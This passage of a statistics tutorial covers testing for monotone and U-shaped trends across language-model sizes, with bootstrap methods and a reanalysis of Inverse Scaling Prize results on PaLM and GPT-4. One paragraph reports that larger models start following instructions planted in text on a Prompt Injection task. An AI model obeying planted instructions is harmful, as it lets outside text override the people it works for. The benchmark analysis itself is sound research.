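Davidov calls this a Type III error, meaning the rejection of a null hypothesis when neither it nor the alternative is true, and works out exactly when it happens. For a test of a decline, it is enough that the model sizes can be split into a group of smaller sizes and a group of larger sizes that isotonic regression does not pool together. Many non-monotone curves meet that condition. More data make the error more likely because the test gets better at detecting that the curve isn't flat.

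Other trend tests can fail in the same way. In one of Hothorn's examples, rats received either no sodium dichromate or one of five doses. Their blood urea nitrogen was higher at the second-highest dose but fell back at the highest. The Williams contrast between the top two doses and the control had a p-value below 0.0001, although the highest dose alone did not differ significantly from the control (p = 0.76). Hothorn notes that toxicologists sometimes can't accept a trend claim after such a downturn, and suggests also requiring a significant difference between the control and the highest dose. For model sizes, this would mean requiring a significant difference between the smallest and largest models. That would prevent a trend claim for a U-shape that returns to its starting level, but not for the 60, 50, 58 example, in which the largest model really is worse than the smallest.

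Finance researchers have had the same argument about whether expected returns rise steadily with some characteristic of an asset. Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, criticized a test from Patton and Timmermann (2010), *Monotonicity in asset returns*, because it assumes the relation is monotone and can therefore conclude that returns strictly increase when they don't.

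### Testing the assumption of monotonicity

A second test can make monotonicity the null hypothesis and compare it with unrestricted accuracies. Its statistic is the distance between the observed scores and the isotonic fit:

Σ nᵢ(pᵢ − mᵢ)² / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

In the running example, only the middle pair contributes to the statistic. Each score in the pair is one point from its fitted value, and the statistic is 0.25. Adding this to Bartholomew's statistic of 5.27 gives the ordinary statistic of 5.52.

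The null hypothesis now includes every monotone curve, so the critical value must be valid for the flat line, which is the monotone curve most likely to produce reversals by chance. The distribution is the same mixture, except that a fit with ℓ levels now leaves k − ℓ degrees of freedom. The p-value for the example is 0.80, so the scores are compatible with a monotone decline.

They are also compatible with many other curves. The 5% critical value is about 6.2, so if the 2B and 8B models were the only pair in the wrong order, the 8B model would have to score ten points above the 2B model before the test rejected monotonicity. In *Adaptive Critical Value for Constrained Likelihood Ratio Testing*, Al Mohamad, Goeman and colleagues (2018) offer a test that is usually better at finding a single reversal. They replace the mixture with one chi-square distribution, whose degrees of freedom depend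 on how much pooling the observed scores needed, and prove that the false-positive rate stays within its limit. One pooled pair gives one degree of freedom and a critical value of 3.84, so a reversal of about eight points would be enough to reject monotonicity. In their comparison with three means, the new test gained up to 11 percentage points of power for some true patterns and lost up to 7 for others.

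Colombi and Forcina (2014), in *Testing order restrictions in contingency tables*, combine the two tests by using the joint distribution of their statistics to choose between three conclusions: no evidence of a difference, a difference in the stated order, or a difference that violates the order. Researchers can separately set the chance of each wrong conclusion when all the means are equal. Colombi and Forcina also found that making it harder to declare an order when the order is false makes it harder to declare a violation, so more cases end with no conclusion.

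Davidov's safe test is a two-step version. The first step tests whether the data are consistent with the stated order. If they are, Davidov calls this a certificate of validity, and the second step tests equality as usual. If the first step rejects the order, the researcher doesn't report a trend, however small the p-value from the equality test, and reconsiders the assumptions. The test is called "safe" because the chance of a Type III error goes to zero as the sample grows.

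Davidov's simulations used a simpler restriction, with two means that are both zero under the null hypothesis and never negative under the alternative. In one setting that broke the restriction, with 50 observations, the ordinary test mistakenly rejected the null in favor of the alternative 95.5% of the time, and the safe test 4.3%. The safe test lost little power, still detecting the effect 98% of the time when the restriction only just held. But in another setting, closer to satisfying the restriction, the safe test made the error 75% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary test. Its error rate there rose from 57% at 10 observations to 78% at 20, before falling to 75% at 50.

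The running example passes both steps if items are the only source of noise and the researcher predicted a decline. With separate items, the p-values are 0.034 for equality and 0.80 for monotonicity. But at this sample size, the monotonicity step would miss nearly every modest reversal. For example, if the true accuracies at three sizes were 62%, 55% and 58%, and the observed scores matched them exactly, the safe test would report a decline with about 460 to 2,500 items per model. Detecting the upturn would require a larger benchmark.

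A stricter method requires a significant drop at every step. This controls the risk of calling a non-monotone curve a steady decline, but Colombi and Forcina mention serious drawbacks, and an obvious one for a size series is low power. With 300 shared items, a true decline of three points per step is only about one standard error, so the method would almost always miss it. The running example fails this test because the 8B model scored higher than the 2B model.

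## What does it take to show a U-shape?

To show a U-shape, a paper needs evidence both that expected performance falls over the smaller sizes and that it rises over the larger ones. Even strong evidence of the fall is not evidence of the rise. The running example can't support a U-shape because its largest model has the lowest score.

Suppose instead that the four models had scored 60%, 52%, 50% and 58%, each on its own 300 questions. These scores dip and then recover. Suppose also that another family of the same four sizes had scored 70%, 55%, 50% and 50%, falling and then leveling off. A test for a U-shape should be able to distinguish these two patterns.

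### Why a significant quadratic term is not enough

Researchers usually test for a U by fitting a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², where x is the logarithm of model size. They report a U if c is positive and significant. More careful researchers also check that the parabola's lowest point, at x = −b/(2c), lies between the smallest and largest sizes.

The flattening scores pass both checks. The quadratic term has a two-sided p-value of 0.008, and the lowest point falls between 8 and 32 billion parameters. But the 32B model scored the same as the 8B model. A parabola can't level off, so one that bends enough to match a steep drop followed by a gentle one has to turn upwards soon afterwards.

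The choice of axis can produce the same error. If accuracy falls by three points each time model size quadruples, the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and the quadratic term is zero. On a linear axis, the parabola that best fits the same four scores turns upwards at about 23 billion parameters.

*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) gives a real example from a study of AI use and creativity. In 188 worker-supervisor pairs, workers rated their AI use from 1 to 7 and supervisors rated the workers' creativity. The fitted parabola peaked at 4.5, and the study concluded that heavy use makes people less creative. But 38% of the workers had AI-use ratings between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% had ratings between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the workers who used AI least, the decline at high use disappeared, even though all the heavy users remained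 in the data. In a series of model sizes, a large gap between the two smallest models could likewise create an apparent recovery among the largest.

### A fall and a rise, each shown separately

Showing a U-shape requires testing the fall and the rise separately and finding both significant. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis is that at least one of the two is missing, and its p-value is the larger of the two separate p-values. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because both must be significant. If there is no rise, the test for a rise is significant at most 5% of the time, and also requiring a significant fall can only lower that rate.

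In the dipping series, accuracy falls by ten points from the smallest model to the 8B model. The standard error is 4.0 points, so z is 2.47 and the one-sided p-value is 0.007. Accuracy then rises by eight points from the 8B model to the largest, with a z of 1.97 and a p-value of 0.024. The p-value for the U is the larger of the two, 0.024.

Multiplying the two p-values, which gives about 0.0002, is roughly right only if a flat line is the sole alternative to a U. Accuracy may also drop sharply and then stay level. In that case the fall is almost certainly significant, so only the test for a rise protects against a false U.

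The p-value of 0.024 is valid only if the researcher named the 8B model as the trough before seeing the scores. Otherwise the researcher could also have picked the 2B model, and has to double the p-value to 0.049. Without this correction, a researcher who took the lower of the two middle scores as the trough would find a false U up to 8.8% of the time if accuracy really dropped after the smallest model and then stayed level. With k sizes there are k − 2 possible troughs, so with eight sizes the correction multiplies the p-value by six. A researcher who would also have reported an inverted U should double the corrected p-value, which gives 0.097 in the example.

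A p-value of 0.049 is fragile evidence. Even if the true accuracies were 60%, 52%, 50% and 58%, a new set of 300 questions per model would give a corrected p-value below 0.05 only about half the time. Run-to-run variation of one point would raise the p-value from 0.049 to 0.06. Testing every model on the same questions can lower the p-value. If each pair of models disagreed on 29% of the questions, as in the earlier example, the corrected p-value would be 0.009, but run-to-run variation of two points would still raise it above 0.05.

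The test also doesn't rule out that the 2B model's expected accuracy is above the smallest model's, in which case performance would rise, fall and rise again. Requiring a significant change at every step would address this, but *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* (Kostyshak, 2017) points out that such tests have low power around the turning point, because neighbouring groups there should have similar values if the U is real. In the example, the drop from 52% to 50% is only half a standard error.

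Kostyshak's test smooths the data just enough to leave a curve with no peaks and at most one valley. If that takes unusually heavy smoothing, the data are evidence against a U-shape. But passing the test doesn't show a U-shape, because a monotone curve passes too. With only four model sizes, there is also almost nothing to smooth.

### Testing the slopes of a parabola

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, apply the same principle to the fitted parabola. They test whether its slope is negative at the smallest x and positive at the largest:

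b + 2cx_min < 0 and b + 2cx_max > 0.

Showing a U-shape takes two ordinary one-sided tests, one that the curve slopes down at the low end of the data and one that it slopes up at the high end, and both must be significant. Sasabuchi showed in 1980 that the likelihood-ratio test for such a pair of conditions takes this form. An equivalent method for a 5% test is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the turning point and check that it lies entirely within the range of the data.

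Lind and Mehlum illustrate the test with the Kuznets curve, which says that inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. In 232 observations from 29 countries, the linear and quadratic terms had t-values of 2.77 and 2.89 (ignoring signs), but the slope at the rich end had a t-value of only 1.85, for a one-sided p-value of 0.03. This still supports an inverted U, but much more weakly than the usual test suggested. They found seven articles in the *American Economic Review* since 2001 that had used regression to identify a U or inverted U, and none had used this test. They thought most published claims were probably safe anyway, except where the turning point was close to the end of the data. That exception applies to any series of four model sizes, because the turning point is always close to an end.

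For the dipping series, the slopes are −12.8 and +11.2 points per fourfold increase in size, and the p-value is 0.006. This is lower than 0.024 because the fit uses all four scores to estimate each slope. The fit also needs no correction for choosing a trough, but it assumes that the true curve is a parabola.

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) argues that this assumption is unjustified and that the test is invalid without it. In simulations with realistic curves that weren't U-shaped, such as y = log(x), the Lind-Mehlum test could reach a false-positive rate of 100%. The flattening series shows how this happens. With 300 questions per model, the fitted slope at the largest size is positive but not significant (p = 0.14). With 1,000 questions and the same accuracies, p falls to 0.03 and the test indicates a U-shape, although the scores never rise. Lind and Mehlum's software package for the test,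 *utest* (2025), also handles generalized linear models, which suit right-or-wrong answers better than ordinary linear regression does. The test still needs a correct assumption about the shape with these models.

### Two lines instead of a parabola

Simonsohn's alternative is to split the data at a breakpoint and fit one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The data pass the test for a U if the lines slope in opposite directions and both slopes are significant. The true curve doesn't have to consist of two straight lines, because each line only estimates the average slope in its region. The lines also don't have to meet, and forcing them to would let data on one side affect the slope on the other, as happens when fitting a parabola.

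The hard part of the two-lines test is choosing the breakpoint. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves it to strengthen the line with weaker evidence, which weakens the other line. In the simulations, this had more power than the other ways of choosing it. Splitting at the turning point of a fitted parabola, which Simonsohn had once recommended, was the worst. In the creativity study, the two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81.

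Four sizes can be divided between the two lines in only one way, since each line needs at least two sizes. The lines for the dipping series run from 60% to 52% (z = −1.98) and from 50% to 58% (z = 1.97), so the p-value is 0.024. A researcher who had planned this test would not have to double that p-value. A significant result would also rule out a zigzag, because performance that falls at the first of three steps and rises at the last can turn only once. However, the test is weak when most of the fall or rise happens at the middle step.

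Soon after Simonsohn published the test, Yair Heller found a case in which its false-positive rate was about 20% instead of 5%. The noise was greater in a flat part of the curve than elsewhere, but the regression assumed equal noise throughout. Simonsohn fixed the problem with robust standard errors, which don't make that assumption. This only partly helps with a series of model sizes, because robust errors calculated from individual answers still leave out run-to-run variation.

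The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had passed on Heller's message, wrote in *Post-publication review succeeds* (2017) that he didn't accept the framework of hypothesis tests and false-positive rates that both of them were using. One reason to doubt it is that a U is often the sum of two opposing effects, and the size of each effect may matter more than whether the sum changes direction. That is a good reason to measure the effects separately where possible, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe a paper whose main claim is that the curve turned.

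### Umbrella tests

The Mack-Wolfe test extends the Jonckheere-Terpstra test to curves that change direction once, such as a U or an inverted U (an "umbrella"). For a U with its trough at the 8B model, the test takes each pair of sizes up to the trough and counts how often the smaller model's answer is better. It then takes each pair from the trough onwards and counts how often the larger model's answer is better. If the trough's location is unknown, software can estimate the p-value by simulation.

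In the dipping series, with the trough specified in advance, z is 2.6 and the one-sided p-value is 0.005. The flattening series has no rise, yet its result is stronger, with a z of 3.7 and a p-value of 0.0001. This happens because the null hypothesis is that all groups are equal, and the alternative needs only one strict inequality somewhere on the umbrella, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software. A curve that falls and never recovers satisfies that alternative. The test therefore can't establish that performance turned, though it has good power when theory already guarantees an umbrella and the only question is whether there is any effect.

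### MCP-Mod: several candidate shapes at once

Drug developers often have to find a dose-response curve from four or five doses, which is close to the problem of a size series. One of their methods is MCP-Mod, short for "multiple comparison procedure and modelling". It has these steps:

1. Before seeing the data, list a few plausible shapes, including the expected accuracy at each size up to a shift and a change of scale.
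2. Turn each shape into a contrast, a weighted sum of the scores. When the sizes have equal numbers of items, the best weights are the shape's expected values minus their average.
3. Divide each contrast by its standard error to get a z-value and take the largest. Judge it against the distribution of the largest of several correlated z-values, which corrects for having tried them all.
4. If the result is significant, fit the best-supported curve, or average several, and use it for estimates.

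Suppose the researcher lists a steady decline, an early drop followed by a plateau, and a symmetrical U. Their weights are (3, 1, −1, −3), (3, −1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The z-values for the dipping series are 0.6, 2.0 and 2.8, so the U fits best, and its p-value after correction is about 0.007. For the flattening series they are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.6, so the plateau correctly fits best.

The U contrast is also significant in the flattening series, so a researcher who looked only at that contrast would report a U. As with Bartholomew's test, rejecting a flat line doesn't prove that the winning shape is the true one. In the dipping series, the gap between 2.8 for the U and 2.0 for the plateau is modest. MCP-Mod is therefore good at detecting an effect of size when the shape is uncertain, but a claim of a U should still pass the separate tests for a fall and a rise. Step 4 is of limited use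 with only four scores.

The next table compares the tests on the two series. All p-values assume separate questions for each model and no run-to-run variation.

| Test | Dipping series: 60, 52, 50, 58 | Flattening series: 70, 55, 50, 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic term (two-sided) | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Lind-Mehlum | 0.006 | 0.14 (0.03 with 1,000 items) |
| Mack-Wolfe, trough named in advance | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
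| MCP-Mod, three shapes | 0.007, best shape a U | below 0.0001, best shape a plateau |
| Two lines | 0.024 | 0.50 |
| Fall and rise, corrected for two possible troughs | 0.049 | 1.0 |

The tests in the last two rows give the weakest results for the dipping series, but they are the only tests in the table that are valid for a U regardless of the curve's exact shape.

### Six U-shapes from four models

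The best-known claim of U-shaped scaling concerns the eleven winning tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie and colleagues had selected because larger models did worse on them. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested these tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. They classed six tasks as U-shaped, four as inverse scaling and one as improving with size.

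Each curve covers four model sizes, with one model at each. The paper has no error bars, no statistical test and no explicit rule for how large a rise must be to count. Its labels also aren't fully consistent. On NeQA, which adds "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose before it fell, but the paper still labels the curve "U-shaped". On Prompt Injection, which tests whether models ignore instructions planted in a text, the loss went from 0.3 to 1.8 to 2.2, then down to 1.7. The paper labels this curve "inverse", although performance partly recovered. With one solved example in the prompt, the losses were 0.1, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.4, and the paper labels that curve "U-shaped". The conference version, *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), has the same labels for the original prompts and still has no test of shape.

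The separate tests for a fall and a rise can fill the gap, using the number of questions that McKenzie and colleagues list for each task. All six U-shapes pass easily if the choice of questions is the only source of noise. The weakest is NeQA, which has 300 questions and a z of 2.9 for the rise. The last column of the next table shows how large the run-to-run standard deviation, τ, can be before the corrected p-value exceeds 0.05.

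| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Largest τ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | answer a negated question | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 2.9 |
| Memo Trap | end a famous quotation with a different word | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 2.9 |
| Resisting Correction | repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 3.5 |
| Sig Figs | round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 5.0 |
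| Hindsight Neglect | judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 9.3 |
| Modus Tollens | recognize a valid argument | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 27 |

Nobody has published repeated runs of these PaLM models, so τ is unknown. It would not have to be very large to undo the evidence for the first two or three U-shapes. The Modus Tollens U-shape is probably the least secure, although it looks the safest. Every correct answer in that task is "Yes", so a slight general preference for "Yes" or "No" can move accuracy from one extreme to the other. McKenzie and colleagues tested another family at successive points in training and saw the score flip several times at every model size. If a run were equally likely to end near 0% or 100%, τ would be 50 points.

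The rise on NeQA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs depends on the 540B model alone, and the fall on Hindsight Neglect, Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens depends on the 1B model alone. This is unavoidable with four sizes, because a trough at the second or third size leaves only one model on one side of it. But the 1B model is especially weak evidence, because it wasn't one of the original PaLM models and it trained on 40 billion tokens, while the others trained on 780 billion. Without it, performance on Hindsight Neglect, Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens improves with size. The dip on Memo Trap shrinks to 2.5 points, which is within item sampling error, and only NeQA and Sig Figs still show a clear fall and rise.

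Other model families provide better evidence for some of the falls. On Hindsight Neglect, every family that McKenzie and colleagues tested started near chance and then dropped below it. The rises have less support. On Sig Figs, PaLM recovered strongly, but two other families stayed near chance and the rest fell well below it. McKenzie and colleagues also objected that the largest PaLM model still did worse than small ones on NeQA, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction. A curve can be a U under the definition used here without regaining its starting level, but the objection counts against the more hopeful reading that scale solves these problems. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that a U-shape doesn't mean a task is solved.

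A single score can determine whether a task counts as U-shaped. An earlier version of the paper accidentally swapped the 62B model's results on NeQA and Hindsight Neglect. With the wrong number, NeQA's scores would have been 43.7, 46.3, 44.8 and 40.0, with no dip in the middle. Correcting the swap raised the number of U-shapes among the first four tasks from two to three.

Prompts also had a large effect. In Pattern Match Suppression, models must break a repeating pattern. With the original prompt, PaLM scores fell from 4.8% to almost zero as model size increased. When Wei and colleagues put a randomly chosen solved example before each question, the 540B model reached 24.4% and they classed the task as U-shaped. The same model scored 0.2% with one fixed example used for every question, and the task returned to inverse scaling. A claim of a U-shape on this task therefore applies to a model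 family with a particular prompt.

### GPT-4 and later models

OpenAI reported another reversal on Hindsight Neglect in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. The task has 315 questions, so item sampling error can't explain a jump that large. But the rise again depends on one model, and McKenzie and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 belongs in the same series as its predecessors. They didn't know how much computation was used to train it or whether the tested version had received extra training from human feedback. The result proved that the failure wasn't permanent, which is what a forecaster most needed to know, but it didn't show that larger size caused the improvement.

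GPT-4's results on other tasks were mixed. It did well on Into the Unknown, where models must choose which new piece of information would help answer a question, even though PaLM's score had dropped from 50.4% to 36.7%. But it scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

Newer studies of these tasks don't settle the shape of the curves. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them, but varied how long each model reasoned instead of its size. Most of the trends were flat or rising, so longer reasoning didn't generally bring the old failures back, but these results don't show how performance changes with model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still uses Hindsight Neglect as its example of inverse scaling, with the 2023 data. Those data fairly describe most of the model families in the contest but are a poor guide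 to larger models.

### Does the distractor-task explanation help?

A good explanation can make a U more believable than four scores alone. Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task with a different answer. Small models can do neither task and score near chance. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they choose the wrong answer. Large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task.

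Hindsight Neglect fits this account well. The examples in the prompt are all bets whose outcomes matched the odds, so the rule "the bet was right if it paid off" works for all of them but fails on the final question. PaLM's scores went from 46.7%, near chance, to 20.0% and eventually to 88.3%. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that simply couldn't do the task would score about 50%. A score of 20% is therefore evidence of a systematic error, regardless of what the models on either side of it scored. Into the Unknown also fits if PaLM reached only the middle stage and GPT-4 got past it.

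The explanation fits Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens less well, because their curves should begin near chance but the smallest PaLM model scored 92.6% and 100% on them. McKenzie and colleagues thought a later recovery made sense for distractor tasks and for tasks with misleading examples, a group that includes NeQA, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. They found the outcome harder to predict when the prompt conflicts with memorized text, as in Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, or when models imitate common human errors, as they may on Modus Tollens. Three of the six U-shapes come from these less predictable groups.

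Another weakness is that Wei and colleagues proposed the idea after seeing the curves. They call it speculative and did no experiment to test the mechanism. McKenzie and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the inverted U they found in several model families on Prompt Injection, in which small models can't do the task, medium-sized ones can, and large ones start following the planted instruction. This kind of explanation can account for a fall, a rise or a turn in either direction, depending on which ability appears first. It gains support only when it predicts something that the accuracy curve hasn't already shown.

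NeQA would allow such a test, because each negated question has an ordinary version. If the explanation is right, accuracy on the ordinary versions should rise over the same model sizes where accuracy on the negated ones falls, and stay high when negated accuracy recovers. Wei and colleagues caution that measuring the distractor alone would be imperfect, since the two abilities may interact. The test would still distinguish a medium-sized model that ignores "not" from one that has become worse at answering questions, which is impossible using only accuracy on the negated questions.

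## What can a bootstrap say with so few sizes?

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times and repeating the analysis on each resample. If a benchmark's 300 questions are a random sample of similar questions, drawing 300 of them with replacement imitates collecting a new benchmark. The spread of the results over thousands of draws estimates how much the result would vary from one such benchmark to another. The method suits complicated curves because it needs no formula for the standard error.

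A bootstrap measures only the variation in what it resamples. Researchers can resample questions, training runs, model sizes, or residuals (the gaps between the scores and a fitted curve), and these choices support different claims. Increasing the number of draws from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the interval more stable but doesn't account for sources of noise that weren't resampled.

### Questions and training runs

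In the running example, accuracy falls by 2.5 points for every fourfold increase in size. Resampling the questions gives this slope a standard error of 1.0 points and a 95% interval from −4.5 to −0.5, if models close in size agree more often by the amounts assumed in the section on order-restricted tests. Each draw has to use the same questions for all four models. Drawing separately for each model ignores that they answered the same questions and raises the standard error to 1.3 points. If the questions come in groups, the researcher should draw whole groups.

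This interval supports a claim about the four checkpoints on questions of this kind, but not about training, because every resample contains the same four checkpoints.

Resampling training runs needs more than one run per size. With a single run, every draw picks the same checkpoint and the estimated run-to-run variation is zero. With R runs per size, the method works but underestimates the variance of their average, giving (R − 1)/R of the correct value. The standard error is 29% too small with two runs, 18% too small with three and 5% too small with ten, the number of runs per size in PolyPythias. Multiplying each drawn run's deviation from the average for its size by √(R/(R − 1)) corrects this.

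A researcher with one run per size can take an estimate of τ, the run-to-run standard deviation, from similar models. In each resample, the researcher adds random noise with that standard deviation to each model's score. With a τ of 2 points, the slope's standard error in the running example rises from 1.0 to 1.3, and the interval becomes −5.1 to +0.1.

### A hierarchical bootstrap for a trend

When there are several runs at each size, one procedure can cover both kinds of noise:

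1. At each size, draw R runs with replacement from the R runs of that size.
2. Draw n questions with replacement, and use the same draw for every run at every size.
3. Average the results to get one accuracy for each size.
4. Calculate the trend, such as the slope or the gap between the smallest and largest models.
5. Repeat about 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The bootstrap keeps the sizes fixed, so the interval applies only to models of these sizes trained in this way. Part of the noise is specific to one run on one question, and resampling both runs and questions counts the variance of that part two to three times, which tends to make the interval slightly too wide.

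Rare failures are a more serious problem, because a bootstrap can't resample a failure that isn't in the sample. If 20% of runs fail to learn a task and the researcher trains three models of one size, there is a 51% chance that none of them fails, in which case the resamples contain only successes. The interval could then be far too narrow for tasks like those on which Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of runs.

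### Why resampling the sizes fails

Ivgi and colleagues also used a hierarchical bootstrap, but they resampled the sizes as well. At each size, they had five runs of the final training stage but only one of the main stage. Resampling all the scores as one pool would have captured only the variation from the final stage, and they expected the main stage to matter more. So they drew sizes with replacement, then drew runs within each chosen size. This made their intervals considerably wider. They note that most resamples leave out some sizes.

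Bootstrap resampling from four sizes leaves too little data. There are only 35 distinct resamples (ignoring order), and 9% of draws contain all four sizes. In 34% of draws there are at most two distinct sizes, so a straight line either fits perfectly or, if all four picks are the same model, is undefined. That share falls to 10% with five sizes and well under 1% with eight. Even with eight sizes, about a third of draws leave out the largest model, which often provides most of the evidence for a trend.

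Working out every resample in the running example gives a 95% interval of −7 to +2 for the slope. The lower end is the drop from the 8B model to the 32B model, and the upper end is the rise from the 2B model to the 8B model. The interval happens to be close to the ordinary formula's −7.5 to +2.5, but each end depends on just two scores.

The slope in any resample is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of models. With four sizes, any given pair determines the slope by itself in 5.6% of the usable resamples. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval excludes zero only if all six pairs slope in the same direction. Bootstrapping four sizes therefore amounts to checking whether the scores are in perfect order, which has the 8.3% false-positive rate worked out earlier.

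A bootstrap that resamples model sizes imitates a study that picked its sizes at random. Researchers choose their sizes deliberately, usually with roughly even spacing, so a new study would probably include a small, a medium and a large model again.

Ivgi and colleagues had eight sizes for most of their results, which is much safer than four. But when they compared two ways of proportioning a network's width and depth, they had eight sizes for one and five for the other. They concluded that the slopes differed slightly, even after allowing for their 95% intervals. Each size in that comparison had only one run, so their method only resampled the sizes. The scores lay very close to a line, so the conclusion may well be right, but an interval from resampling five points is weak support for it.

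Their results also show that resampling finished runs can't capture the effect of how the training settings were chosen. On SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, the slope was −0.22 ± 0.01 when they tuned the settings separately for each size, and −0.30 ± 0.07 when every size used the settings of a large model. Neither interval contains the other estimate. Every resample behind an interval used the same method of choosing settings, so the interval couldn't include the effect of changing it.

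In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty about the next token falls as a model is given more of the preceding text. For one dataset, only the first few points had clearly settled, and they fitted a line to three. They call a bootstrap from three points "essentially degenerate", and 78% of such resamples contain at most two distinct points. They kept the three-point estimate of the exponent, 0.265, but took its error of 0.016 from a bootstrap of four points. They say that this error reflects the choice of points to fit and isn't purely statistical. That caution is right, since resampling four points has the faults described above.

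Cagnetta and colleagues also compared bootstrap errors with those from the usual formula when they fitted lines to the correlation between tokens at different distances. Both methods gave an error of 0.06 with 15 points. With six points, the formula gave 0.13 and the bootstrap 0.16, and they reported the larger. Another exponent had a bootstrap error of only 0.003, but fits with other model types and ranges gave values from 0.31 to 0.34, so the choice of model and range mattered more than the error the bootstrap measured.

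### Resampling the residuals

A residual bootstrap keeps every model size in each resample. The researcher fits a curve, draws residuals with replacement, adds one to each fitted score and refits. The method assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the noise is equally large at every size.

With only four scores, a bootstrap can make weak evidence look overwhelming. In the running example, the fitted line has residuals of 0, −1.5, +3 and −1.5 points. Even the resample of these residuals that tilts the line upwards the most leaves it falling by 0.7 points per step, so every resample shows a decline. The bootstrap's 95% interval for the slope is −4.0 to −1.0 points per step, but the ordinary test of the same slope gives a p-value of 0.16.

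The bootstrap interval is too narrow partly because a line with two parameters can fit four scores closely even when they are mostly noise. The residuals are then smaller than the noise, and the standard error comes out at 0.8 instead of 1.16. Multiplying the residuals by √2 would correct that, but the percentiles would still not account for uncertainty in the noise estimate. The ordinary interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side to account for it. If the bootstrap slopes roughly follow a bell curve, pure noise at four sizes would produce an interval that excludes zero about 30% of the time, or 19% with the enlarged residuals.

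A bootstrap is less vulnerable when the grid of runs is larger. In *M3*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models of stock-market orders at five sizes, each with four amounts of data, and fitted a five-parameter curve to the 20 losses. From 2,000 residual resamples, they got an exponent of 0.379 for model size, with a 95% interval from 0.259 to 0.510. They say the interval assumes their curve is the right form and, because they had only one loss for each combination, omits run-to-run variation.

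If each loss came from its own run, the residuals contain training noise, mixed with any error in the curve, so the bootstrap may partly account for that noise. It would still miss chance error shared by all four losses at one size, because it shuffles the 20 residuals as though they were independent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a better check on the curve, predicting the four losses at each size from the losses at the other sizes. The average error was 0.66%, or about 0.04 in loss, while their fitted curve falls by about 0.57 between the smallest and largest models.

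A residual bootstrap can't show that the curve has the wrong shape. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) studied models that run text through the same layers several times. The researchers fitted three curves to models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss with 16. The typical error was 0.257 for a curve in which every pass is equally useful, 0.031 for a power law and 0.009 for a curve in which the benefit levels off. Bootstrapping the first curve would have refitted the same wrong shape to every resample.

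In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) resampled prediction errors instead. They fitted four laws to short training runs of image models and predicted the accuracy of longer ones. In one evaluation on satellite images, the simplest law had an average error of 0.34 points (interval 0.24 to 0.46), and their own law had 0.54 (0.42 to 0.66). They resampled the 24 longer runs without refitting the laws, so the intervals show how much the average error depends on which runs they tested, but not how much the laws would change with new data. Runs of different lengths also shared their early training, so the 24 results are not independent. All the runs used a single seed, which the paper lists as a limitation.

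### The wild bootstrap

The wild bootstrap keeps each residual at its own model size and randomly multiplies it by +1 or −1. This allows the noise to differ between sizes, which matters if small models vary more between runs than large ones.

With four sizes, the residuals can have only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of signs. In the running example, the smallest model lies exactly on the fitted line, so its residual is zero whatever the sign, and its score is the same in every resample. That leaves eight distinct patterns. Their slopes run from −3.4 to −1.6, and since each extreme occurs in an eighth of the draws, this range is also the 95% interval. It is even narrower than the residual bootstrap's interval.

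The smallest and largest models influence a fitted line the most, so their residuals tend to be especially small. With four evenly spaced sizes, the residual at either end has only 30% of the noise variance, while the residual at each middle size has 70%. Standard corrections enlarge the residuals to compensate, but they have no effect on a residual that happens to be zero.

Another version of the bootstrap starts from a flat line and flips the signs of the scores' deviations from it. The lowest two-sided p-value it can give is 0.125 (2/16) with four sizes and 0.0625 (2/32) with five. It needs at least six sizes to get below 0.05.

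Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, used a wild bootstrap with 4,000 resamples for power laws with an offset. They added a correction known as BCa, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", which changes the percentiles at the ends of the interval. Instead of the 2.5th percentile, for example, it uses

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ − 1.96))),

where Φ converts a z-value into a probability. The number z₀ depends on how many resamples fall below the original estimate, and a measures how lopsided the estimates are when the researcher leaves out one point at a time.

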